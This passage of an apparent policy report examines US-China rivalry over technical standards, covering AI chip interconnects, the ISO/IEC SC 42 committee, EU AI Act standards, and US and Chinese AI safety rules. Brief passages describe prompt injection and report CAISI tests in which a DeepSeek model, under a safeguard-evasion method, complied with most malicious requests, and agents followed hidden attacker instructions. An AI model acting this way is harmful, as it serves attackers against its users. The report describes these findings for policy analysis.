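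The American side has no single standard either. Nvidia links its chips with NVLink, which it owns. Other companies formed a consortium to write UALink, an open equivalent that chips from different makers can use, according to SemiAnalysis' *UALink*. The consortium had more than 120 members by 2026 and published four new specifications in early April, according to Alibaba Cloud Infrastructure's *How UALink 2.0 and CXL Are Redefining AI Scale‑Up Interconnects*. Engineers at a large Chinese cloud company are therefore following the American-led specification closely.

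Export controls made UnifiedBus more urgent for Huawei, but companies would probably have produced competing links without them. UALink, for example, exists because Nvidia made a commercial decision to keep NVLink to itself. The controls may also make it harder to merge the two sides' work, because an engineer explaining how an advanced AI chip handles its connections might well go beyond what the American exemption for standards work allows.

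UnifiedBus has no documented foreign adopter. TechRadar doubted that the industry would accept a protocol owned and controlled by one supplier when rival protocols already had several companies behind them. Chinese chipmakers also have reason to hesitate, since Huawei competes with them. Huawei took a more collective approach to optical links, which carry data between chips as light. In July 2026 it joined more than 20 Chinese companies and research bodies in an agreement called OPEN NPO, according to Li (2026), *Huawei joins China Mobile, Baidu to build China's first NPO optical interconnect*.

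Chinese officials and companies are also drafting national standards for AI computing. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) describes a workshop that reviewed ten drafts, seven of them guidance documents because the technology is still changing. Two of the drafts would let different makers' AI chips work together in one cluster, which suggests that Chinese data centres have trouble combining domestic products. Another would have given programmers one way to write software for many kinds of chip. Participants overwhelmingly criticised it because many of the main chipmakers could not meet its requirements, which leaves China some way from a single standard of its own.

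### Links between parts of a chip

Manufacturers increasingly build a processor from several smaller pieces of silicon, called chiplets, inside one package. A shared standard for connecting chiplets would let a company buy some of them from others. The company could also make the expensive chiplets in the newest factories and the rest in older ones, which is attractive to a country with limited access to the newest factories.

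The American-led standard is UCIe. Intel, AMD, Arm, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Samsung and two Taiwanese manufacturers, TSMC and ASE, founded its consortium in March 2022. ChannelDrive reported a month later that VeriSilicon, a chip design company, was among the first members from mainland China.

China has since produced at least two specifications for connecting chiplets. In March 2023 a Chinese research institute and an industry league published ACC 1.0, which DIGITIMES presented as a response to American containment. Design & Reuse reports that its designers put cost first and adapted it to the materials and packaging that Chinese suppliers could provide. The five-part national standard GB/T 46280 followed in August 2025. Another alliance, HiPi, led the work, and representatives of Huawei's chip company HiSilicon and China Mobile's research institute attended the launch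 that December, as SESEC reports in *HiPi Forum Unveils Milestone Chiplet Interconnection Standards*. The part on protocols took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Code of China's *Specification for chiplet interconnection interface* (2025).

| Specification | What it links | Who is behind it | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | AI chips | Nvidia | Proprietary |
| UALink | AI chips | More than 120 companies | First version April 2025, four additions April 2026 |
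| UnifiedBus | AI chips and the rest of a data centre | Huawei | Opened September 2025, revised May 2026 |
| UCIe | Chiplets | Ten American, Asian and British founders | Founded 2022, version 2.0 in 2024 |
| ACC | Chiplets | Chinese institute and industry league | Version 1.0 March 2023 |
| GB/T 46280 | Chiplets | HiPi alliance and Chinese standards officials | Published August 2025, in force 2026 |

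Export controls are a plausible cause of both Chinese chiplet standards, because they give Chinese companies a reason to design for domestic factories and suppliers. The national standard appeared nearly three years after the American chip controls of October 2022. At the launch forum, a speaker from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, called for a self-reliant chiplet industry. But the standard is voluntary, and it does not stop Chinese companies from using UCIe for products meant to be combined with foreign chiplets. There is no sign yet of foreign companies using either Chinese standard.

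### When a separate standard lasts

A new standard causes fragmentation only if it replaces the shared one somewhere. A practical test is whether a company can still sell a product in China that follows only the shared standard, and whether that product will work with others there. Bluetooth earphones pass because Huawei's phones still work with them. Wi-Fi chips without WAPI would have failed in 2004 if Beijing had kept its WAPI mandate, which would have made them illegal to sell.

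AI chip links are harder to classify. A chip built for UALink can't simply be plugged into a UnifiedBus system, but it can't be plugged into Nvidia's either. The market has divided by supplier, and the national division follows because Chinese buyers have fewer foreign suppliers to choose from. Chip links had no shared standard for UnifiedBus to replace. UnifiedBus is, however, also meant to replace TCP/IP inside data centres, which would be a departure from a shared standard, though a data centre could still use the ordinary protocols to reach the outside world.

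Separate standards seem to have lasted where one company or market is large enough to fund them and the products that use them rarely need to connect to anything foreign. NearLink works best when Huawei makes both devices. AI clusters fit these conditions even better, because one operator buys the whole system and the links between chips stay inside one building. Mobile phones don't meet the second condition, because they have to work on foreign networks.

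WAPI shows that a large home market isn't enough for a separate standard to succeed. China was already a large market in 2003, but it depended on foreign companies for Wi-Fi chips, and people carried their laptops between countries. WAPI found a more natural use in power grids, whose equipment stays in one place. TD-SCDMA also disappointed, even though China Mobile, a huge operator, supported it. A standard that rarely needs to work with foreign equipment isn't guaranteed to succeed at home either. Chinese chipmakers, for example, have disagreed over a common programming model.

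The two conditions also don't explain everything, because whether an established standard already existed seems to matter as much. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth were in billions of devices, so their Chinese rivals had to work alongside them, whereas AI chip links were new enough for several designs to start almost level. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, and a separate standard appeared in all three. A fairer test would include Chinese projects that companies abandoned before publishing anything, which are much harder to find.

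Chip connections are the most likely place for a real split, especially if Beijing makes a voluntary standard compulsory in practice. SESEC, writing about a different AI standard, notes that China has an established pattern of making voluntary standards a condition of market access. If state-funded data centres had to buy chips that use a Chinese connection standard, foreign suppliers would face the same choice Intel faced over WAPI in 2004. If they refused, Chinese buyers could now turn to domestic AI chips.

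## The ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence

A government can divide the market for chip connections by deciding what its data centres buy. Standards for managing AI risks are harder to divide this way, because companies that follow different standards can still use each other's products. The main international body for such standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the artificial intelligence subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology.

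### Who runs SC 42

JTC 1 set up SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017 and chose an American, Wael Diab, as its chair, according to the committee history published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SC 42 first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018, the same week that the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE. ISO's Technical Management Board had excluded "societal concerns" from the committee's remit. The delegates in Beijing asked the board to lift this restriction and it agreed, so SC 42 could work on ethics as well as engineering.

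Diab's term runs until the end of 2027, and ANSI, the American national body, still holds the secretariat, according to ISO. Five working groups write most of the texts. Joint groups with other committees cover subjects such as testing, health care and machinery safety.

| Working group | Convenor's country, November 2024 | Convenor's country, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundational standards | Canada | Ireland |
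| 2. Data | United States | China |
| 3. Trustworthiness | Ireland | Ireland |
| 4. Use cases and applications | Japan | Japan |
| 5. Computational methods | China | China |

China has held the convenorship of the computational group since the group was formed. A Chinese expert led the study group that preceded it in 2018, and SC 42 made it a full working group in April 2019, a month before the Huawei listing. China gained the data group's convenorship more recently. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), which covers the Chinese national committee that mirrors SC 42, lists the data group's convenor as Chinese but doesn't explain the change. The United States therefore holds the chair and the secretariat but none of the five convenorships.

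SC 42 has grown quickly. According to ISO, it had published six standards and had 22 in development in December 2020. By September 2024 it had published 32 and had 44 in development, with more than 800 experts taking part, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024). The plan gives the number of participating members as 40 in one place and 45 in another. ISO's page for the committee now lists 59 of its standards as contributing to the United Nations' development goals, so the full total may be a little higher.

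More than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies were due to attend the April 2026 plenary in Singapore, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The United States and China both attended, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

### The two standards on risk

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. An organisation follows it in roughly this order:

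1. It decides which of its AI systems the management system will cover and whom they affect.
2. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it.
3. The organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its systems against them and plans how to treat the risks that are too high. It also assesses the effects on individuals and society.
4. It provides the staff, training and records that the plan needs.
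5. It carries out the plan, and repeats the assessments at set intervals and after any significant change.
6. It measures the results, audits itself and reports to senior managers.
7. It corrects whatever has gone wrong and starts again.

An annex lists 38 controls, measures such as documenting where data came from or telling users how to report a problem. The organisation compares its plan with this list and writes a statement explaining why it adopted or left out each control. An independent auditor can then certify the organisation.

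ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives advice on the third step and can't be used for certification. It adapts ISO's general guidelines on risk management to AI. An organisation identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious each risk is, compares the result with its own criteria, and decides how to treat the risk. Throughout, it keeps records, consults the people affected and watches for changes. According to ISO/IEC's *Guidance on risk management* (2023), any organisation can adapt the advice to its own circumstances.

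The guidance on risk appears to have grown out of a German proposal, not an American or Chinese one, that SC 42 discussed in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2018. A German expert, Peter Deussen, edited it, and another, Susanne Kuch, edited the companion standard for bodies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

### A hospital applies them

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads chest X-rays and moves urgent ones to the front of the queue. Its board adopts a policy and makes the head of radiology responsible. Before testing, the hospital decides that the system must not miss more than 2% of urgent cases in any group of patients.

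The radiologists list the risks. The supplier may have trained the system mostly on adults, staff may stop looking carefully at scans it ranks low, and a software update may change its behaviour. They then test the system on 1,000 old X-rays they know were urgent.

| Patients | Urgent X-rays | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Children | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| All | 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% |

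The system fails for children, although it would pass if the hospital looked only at the total. If the hospital sees 150 urgent X-rays of children a year, about 12 of them would wait in the ordinary queue. The hospital therefore sends every child's X-ray straight to a radiologist. At five minutes each, 2,000 X-rays a year would take about 170 hours of a radiologist's time, and the board decides this is worth it. A small risk remains that somebody records a child's age wrongly, and the head of radiology accepts it in writing.

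The assessment of effects on people also shows that each false alarm pushes other patients back in the queue, so the hospital starts to measure how long they wait. It also checks a sample of low-ranked X-rays every month. Six months later, an internal audit finds that nobody repeated the test after a software update, so the hospital repeats it and changes its procedure for updates.

An outside auditor would check that the hospital had set a criterion, tested the system against it and acted on the result, but would not normally replace the 2% with another figure. If the hospital had chosen 10% and given reasons, the system would have passed for children too, and the hospital could still have earned its certificate.

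### No thresholds for dangerous capabilities

This freedom is sensible for a hospital, which knows its patients better than a committee does, but it is more of a problem for a company that develops the most advanced models. If the company's tests show that a new model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, ISO/IEC 42001 obliges it to assess the risk and decide what to do. But neither standard specifies which test to run, what result is too dangerous or when to withhold the model, so two certified companies could get the same result and make opposite decisions.

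SC 42 has acknowledged part of the gap. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), which argues for a document on generative AI, finds that ISO/IEC 23894 does not list the risk sources specific to systems that generate text, images or sound. It also finds that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls designed for them, and that no ISO standard identifies who should deal with each risk. People proposing a new standard have to show that existing ones are inadequate, so some overstatement is likely, but the scope of the older standards supports them on this point.

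The proposed document covers serious risks, including easier access to malware and to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But its scope is guidance on identifying, analysing and treating risks, with no mention of a limit that a model must not exceed. The draft is not public.

Work on testing is closer to what is missing. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard method for testing generative AI by benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, and by red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A shared method would make two companies' results comparable, but somebody would still have to decide which results were unacceptable. China's national committee also plans to seek international adoption of its own AI benchmarks, including ones for artificial general intelligence, according to SESEC's *Report on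 SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025).

An ISO standard can reasonably leave out thresholds, because experts disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities and a number fixed in 2023 might have meant little by 2026. The committee is also slow. The document on generative AI was proposed in April 2024, and members were still commenting on a draft two years later.

### China's count of 78 standards

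In November 2026 China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them general and 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). A week later People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026) reported that nearly 400 Chinese experts were registered for AI work in ISO and IEC, and that SC 42 accounted for 155 registrations.

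Most of the 78 can't be SC 42 standards already in force. In December 2025 SESEC listed six published SC 42 documents whose development Chinese experts had led, and five more in progress. The other 67 must come mainly from other committees, or from projects begun since. The officials' own examples include a data framework for digital models of cities and guidelines for managing water systems. Others cover eye tracking and software that recognises emotions, and probably belong to JTC 1's committee on user interfaces.

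The total also seems to mix published standards with projects that committees have only just approved. A 2024 Chinese policy document set a target of taking part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026, so a claim to have led 78 suggests a much broader way of counting. The newspaper also gives 78 as the number of Chinese national AI standards that officials are having translated into 12 languages.

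The six published SC 42 documents are of three types:

- Two are full international standards, on data quality and on the design of systems that store and use knowledge.
- Two are technical specifications, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. One covers how to measure the accuracy of systems that sort things into classes, and the other how people can keep control of automated AI systems.
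- Two are technical reports, which only give information. They survey computing methods and the chips used for machine learning.

The committee's records name a Chinese editor for three of the six: the standard on knowledge systems, the specification on human control and the report on computing methods. That is good support for SESEC's list. The specification on human control, the most relevant to safety, sets out a framework for observing and changing a system's state so that a person can intervene.

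The growth in China's number of experts is easier to confirm. SESEC counted 106 Chinese experts in SC 42 in July 2025, about an eighth of the 800 or more experts the whole committee reported a year earlier. The newer figure of 155 counts registrations, so an expert who sits in two groups may appear twice.

### Data quality, generative AI and model security

Chinese officials mention the data quality standard, ISO/IEC 5259-4, most proudly. It describes how an organisation should collect, prepare, label and check data for training and testing machine-learning systems. It is deliberately general and does not prescribe particular tools. SC 42 approved the project in October 2020 and published the standard in July 2024.

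Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the Chinese institute that runs the national AI committee, told People's Daily that European Union institutions had adopted the standard and that it had become an important reference for assessing compliance with European AI rules. The article does not name the institutions or give a date. The claim may be true in a limited sense, because Europe's standards organisations often adopt ISO texts unchanged. They adopted the risk guidance this way in February 2024, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). Such adoption does not by itself give a company that follows the standard a presumption of compliance with EU law.

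China's national body submitted a proposal for ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* in April 2024. By October, the proposer was SC 42 as a whole, the project leader was Qing An of Alibaba, and the contact was Heather Benko, the ANSI employee who manages the committee. Members approved the project in a vote that ran from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025, and a ballot on the committee draft opened on 8 May 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

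Chinese officials call this the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. That may be true if they mean a whole document about risk, but SC 42 was already amending its terminology to cover generative AI. The officials also say the text is ready for Chinese companies to apply directly, but it still has several stages to go.

China may not adopt the finished ISO document. SESEC attended a meeting in December 2025 at which Alibaba Cloud's experts, who also work on the ISO text, proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They planned to borrow the ISO framework but rewrite so much of the technical content to suit Chinese conditions that the result would not count even as a modified adoption. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version before ISO finished, partly to gain a first-mover advantage.

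China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, so organisations there can work to the same management standard as those elsewhere. But its own standard for grading how well an organisation manages AI risk, published in October 2025, borrows only the process from ISO/IEC 23894 and adds a Chinese scoring system. SESEC thinks the common foundation would let a company use much of the same work for Chinese and European purposes. Apparently, risk standards can diverge partially more easily than chip connections can.

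The third Chinese proposal concerns the security of large models while they are answering requests. It covers user inputs, the service that runs the model, the model's outputs and the underlying machines. The dangers include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, and leaks between customers whose requests share the same computers. People's Daily gives no committee or project number for this proposal, so it can't be matched to an ISO record. JTC 1's security committee is already writing guidance on attacks against AI systems and might be the more natural place for the proposal.

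### Americans and Chinese in the same groups

The data-quality series is the clearest case of the two countries working together. China led part 4, an American, Stephen Kwan, edited part 6, and experts from Japan and South Korea edited two other parts. Another American, David Boyd, was convenor of the data working group in November 2024, a few months after it published part 4. Americans in the group now work under a Chinese convenor.

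In the trustworthiness group, Alibaba's Qing An leads the generative-AI project under an Irish convenor, David Filip. Chinese experts sit in all five working groups, according to Chinese officials. ISO does not publish who wrote which paragraph, so it is not possible to tell how much American experts contributed to the Chinese-led texts. Some other countries must have contributed, because a new project in a committee as large as SC 42 needs at least five members to promise experts.

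Export controls have had no visible effect on SC 42's work. The Wi-Fi Alliance restricted a company on the US Entity List in 2019, but there is no public record of SC 42 doing so. Huawei, which is on the list, briefed Chinese officials and companies on progress in SC 42 in April 2026, so it has a prominent part in China's effort there, even though an American organisation administers the committee. Much of what SC 42 discusses, such as record-keeping and risk assessment, has little to do with the advanced chip technology that Washington most wants to protect.

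### The parent committee in Chengdu

Delegates from 27 participating countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, attended the November 2025 Chengdu meeting of JTC 1, which oversees SC 42, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China* (2025). The United States and China each gained something from the meeting. JTC 1 appointed ANSI's Laura Lindsay as its next chair and set up a group under a Chinese convenor to study neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. It also agreed to publish trend reports, led by Chinese experts, on neuromorphic computing and uncrewed systems.

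The only disagreement on record concerned the Chinese-run committee on brain-computer interfaces. SESEC, citing a Chinese account, reported that Japan, the United States and Britain questioned how wide the committee's scope should be. JTC 1's record confirms that a group was reviewing the scope and that JTC 1 asked the group to report at the next meeting, in May 2026. American and Chinese delegations both attended that meeting, in São Paulo, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *4* (2026).

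### Objections and ballots

No SC 42 ballot is known to have split along national lines, but this is weak evidence that none has, because countries' votes are not published. The best public evidence comes from the committee's plenary in Versailles in October 2024. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) names the countries that objected or abstained when members decided whether to hold ballots on six new projects.

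| Proposed project | Proposed editor's country | Objected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine-learning models | China | Britain, United States | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Luxembourg, South Korea, Sweden |
| Removing personal identities from training data | India | United States | Brazil |
| Assessing reliability | India | Australia, Britain, United States | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
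| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Britain, Germany, United States | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |
| Recording ethical implications | South Korea | Britain, Germany | Australia, Brazil |
| Teams of people and machines | Japan | None | Brazil |

The United States objected to the Chinese project and to all three Indian ones, two of which drew more objections than the Chinese one. Britain objected to four of the six, including one from South Korea. The Americans and the British probably thought some of the proposals were weak or unnecessary, though the resolutions do not record their reasons. Political opposition to China would have given Washington little cause to object to the Indian projects as well.

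Seven countries abstained on the Chinese project, more than on any other. Some may have preferred not to take sides between Washington and Beijing, or their experts may have been undecided. China did not object to or abstain on anything at the meeting, including an American-edited preliminary project on language processing.

A new project needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. If all 40 of SC 42's participating members had voted, 14 could have stopped the Chinese project, so the United States and Britain would have needed 12 others to join them. The committee approved the project, which is now ISO/IEC 25623.

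## AI risk and safety rules written in Europe, the United States and China

SC 42's standards let each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so governments that want firmer limits have to set them elsewhere. The European Union has passed a law and asked European standards bodies to write the technical details. The United States relies on voluntary guidance from its standards agency, NIST, while China uses both guidance and compulsory national standards.

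### Why the European request left out ETSI

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, though most of its duties apply later. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, are general. European standards supply the detail, so the engineers who write them help decide what the law requires in practice. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has checked a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, any company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers.

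Three organisations can write these standards. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their members are national standards bodies. ETSI, the European partner in 3GPP, lets companies join directly, including American and Chinese ones. In December 2022 the Commission published a draft request for AI standards addressed only to CEN and CENELEC. The trade site ActuIA linked ETSI's omission to the Commission's complaints that it had let non-European companies influence it and had been slow to reform.

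Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, gave an example of that influence. He blamed non-European companies for ETSI's rejection of a request for a standard that would put Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, into smartphones. ETSI's director-general replied that ETSI had rejected it because of scope and timing, and that it was the only request ETSI had refused in more than thirty years, European Business Review reports. A Commission spokesperson answered that many members of the committee concerned were non-European, but that is true of most of ETSI's work on phones, so it does not explain the refusal.

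The Commission had already passed over ETSI in 2022, for security standards on radio equipment. In *Technical Standardization and Innovation in a Changing Geopolitical Landscape*, Rühlig (2023) attributes this to concern about foreign companies, "not least" Huawei. At the time, representatives of American and Chinese companies held leadership posts in the relevant ETSI groups.

European industry groups objected to the Commission's decision to leave out ETSI. The German digital association Bitkom warned in *Standardisation Request AI* that the decision would seriously harm much of European industry. DIGITALEUROPE (2022), a lobby for technology companies, credited ETSI's success partly to direct membership. Both groups represent companies that are direct members of ETSI, some of them American. The Commission kept to its decision but required CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account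 where appropriate.

### Votes reserved for national bodies

A law that has applied since July 2023 extends the same policy to every standard the Commission requests. According to European Union (2022), the Commission may send requests only to organisations that leave certain decisions to national standards bodies. EU Monitor reproduces the three decisions from the Commission's proposal:

- whether to accept or refuse a request;
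- whether to start the new projects that the request needs;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard.

The Commission reasoned that these decisions might neglect the EU's interests and values if participation were unrestricted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Outside influence over EU standards to be curbed*. Bauer, Erixon and colleagues argue in *In Support of Market-Driven Standards* that the EU could damage a system that works well by seeking more control.

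The change affected ETSI most, since national bodies already ran CEN and CENELEC. But under CEN's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact* (2023), only members from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) can vote on the three decisions. A rule prompted by American and Chinese companies therefore also took these votes from the British, Swiss and Turkish standards bodies.

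The law does not restrict who writes the drafts. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, had counted 143 members in JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. By the group's count, 55% represented companies or consultancies, and almost a quarter of these worked for American companies. Microsoft and IBM had four people each. Civil society made up 9% of the committee.

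The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee. The two results may differ because a self-employed consultant can count as either business or independent, and because a questionnaire covers only the people who answer it. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because the committee's online platform records which national body appointed each expert but not their employer.

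The European rule was mainly a response to China's longer-term rise, and American export controls did not cause it. Rühlig traces Europe's change of attitude to two events in 2020. European officials found that China was already ahead in standards for lithium batteries, and then newspapers reported on New IP, the Huawei-backed plan to redesign the Internet Protocol. The Galileo dispute suggests that the Commission was also worried about companies from other countries.

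### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

CEN and CENELEC had adopted SC 42's guidance on risk unchanged. For AI Act standards, however, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) allows an international standard as a basis only if it is compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with the EU's values.

The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI, unsuitable for Article 17 of the EU's AI Act. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, which is close to what ISO/IEC 42001 describes. But the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had found "foundational differences" in what the two texts mean by risk and in what their management systems are for.

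ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and usually mean the effect on an organisation's own objectives. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and tests show that it wrongly puts 300 of every 10,000 well-qualified older applicants at the bottom of the list. Correcting the software would cost €400,000, while the company expects complaints and lost customers to cost it €150,000 if it does nothing.

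A company that considered only its own objectives would leave the software alone. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts whatever it costs the company. The difference is smaller in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on individuals, so a careful company would notice the 300 people. But it would still set its own criterion for whether 300 was too many. The Act doesn't give a number either, though a regulator can reject the company's answer.

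JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers governance, documentation and control of an AI system from development onwards, for companies in any sector. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse much of its paperwork, but the certificate alone does not bring the legal presumption. This applies equally to American, Chinese and European companies, so the difference between the two standards does not match the US-China divide.

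### Late drafts and a postponed law

The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, but the work fell behind schedule almost immediately.

- May 2023: the Commission makes its first formal request, more than a year before the Act is final.
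- September 2024: CEN and CENELEC report significant delays.
- February 2025: Commission officials review every draft and find problems with the level of detail, with the scope and structure of the standards, and with how they fit together.
- April 2025: CEN and CENELEC expect to finish in 2026, according to Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*.
- June 2025: the Commission replaces its request to match the final Act, with a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks away.
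- October 2025: the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.
- July 2026: CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, the first standard for the Act.
- October 2026: the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

The October 2025 measures went furthest in changing how the committee worked. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the boards had asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that this suspended the usual search for consensus and that many specialists strongly opposed it. Some thought it broke the organisations' own rules. A legal deadline thus changed a European committee's procedures, which the Huawei listing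 never did at 3GPP.

The delay also led the EU to amend the Act in July 2026, and the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), refers to the late standards in its opening explanation. The duties for high-risk systems, most of which were to apply from August 2026, now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

EN 18286, the quality management standard for the EU AI Act, has had legal effect since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). When CEN and CENELEC announced it in July, the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come. The Commission's request for the standards expires at the end of February 2027. If the finished standards prove inadequate, the Commission can write its own technical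 rules under Article 41 of the Act, though it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so at that stage.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained that private bodies were working behind closed doors to write rules with legal force. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

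### NIST's framework and the American AI centre

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, a month before SC 42's guidance on risk. It groups the work into four functions:

1. Govern: make people responsible and set policies.
2. Map: establish what the system is for, who uses it and whom it could hurt.
3. Measure: test the system and track the risks.
4. Manage: decide which risks to treat first, and act.

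NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and offers no certificate. It closely resembles ISO/IEC 23894, and NIST has published a table matching the two. In July 2024 NIST issued a profile for generative AI that added twelve categories of risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and suggested actions for each.

The Trump administration kept the framework but changed its emphasis. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had renamed the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to help ensure American "dominance of international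 AI standards".

CAISI's best-known test, published in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common method of evading safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending e-mail or running code. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had hidden in the material the agents were given.

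The gaps between DeepSeek's models and the American ones are large, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat such tests. But CAISI, the US government office that chose the tests and the American models, had been told to promote American technology. The Action Plan also directs it to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions, which has little to do with safety as SC 42 uses the term. A shared test method, such as the one Singapore has proposed to SC 42, would make results like these harder to dismiss as partisan.

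In January 2026, CAISI asked for information on how to secure AI agents. In February, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, support open-source protocols that let agents work together, and advance research on security and on how agents prove their identity. The initiative relies on companies to write the standards, as they do in 3GPP.

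The US administration opposes international regulation of AI but still competes over technical standards. The Action Plan criticises some international bodies for promoting burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct. It also says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, probably a reference to the ITU proposals. It calls for the United States to argue for American positions inside these bodies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Americans continue to run SC 42, which is consistent with the administration's interest in technical standards.

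### China's framework and its compulsory standards

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. It divides risks into those that come from the technology itself, such as flawed data or models that nobody can explain, and those that come from its use. It pairs these risks with countermeasures. The second version, published in September 2025, added a method for grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It also gave more attention to the risk of people losing control of AI.

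The framework is guidance, but some Chinese standards are compulsory. Since September 2025, one has specified how providers must label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Others are formally voluntary but matter to any company seeking official approval for a chatbot. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, issued in 2024 and later turned into a national standard, is the most specific of these.

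A provider following the 2024 text keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to its model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

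Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework contains pass marks like these. Many of the Chinese test questions are political. The Chinese standard's first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) concludes that China has treated model safety above all as a matter of regime security. It cites a benchmark from a government think tank that tests answers on territorial sovereignty and major national policies. The Chinese rules also address discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, which regulators elsewhere would recognise.

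Wong and Fedasiuk fear that this approach will spread, making it easier for Chinese companies to export models and more expensive for American ones to comply. China is also having its national AI standards translated, which would help a ministry abroad with no AI specialists to copy them. Other governments may not adopt the translated standards, though, and one that did would have to keep the method but replace the content, since it would have no use for questions about Chinese policy.

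### Weapons and loss of control in the three systems

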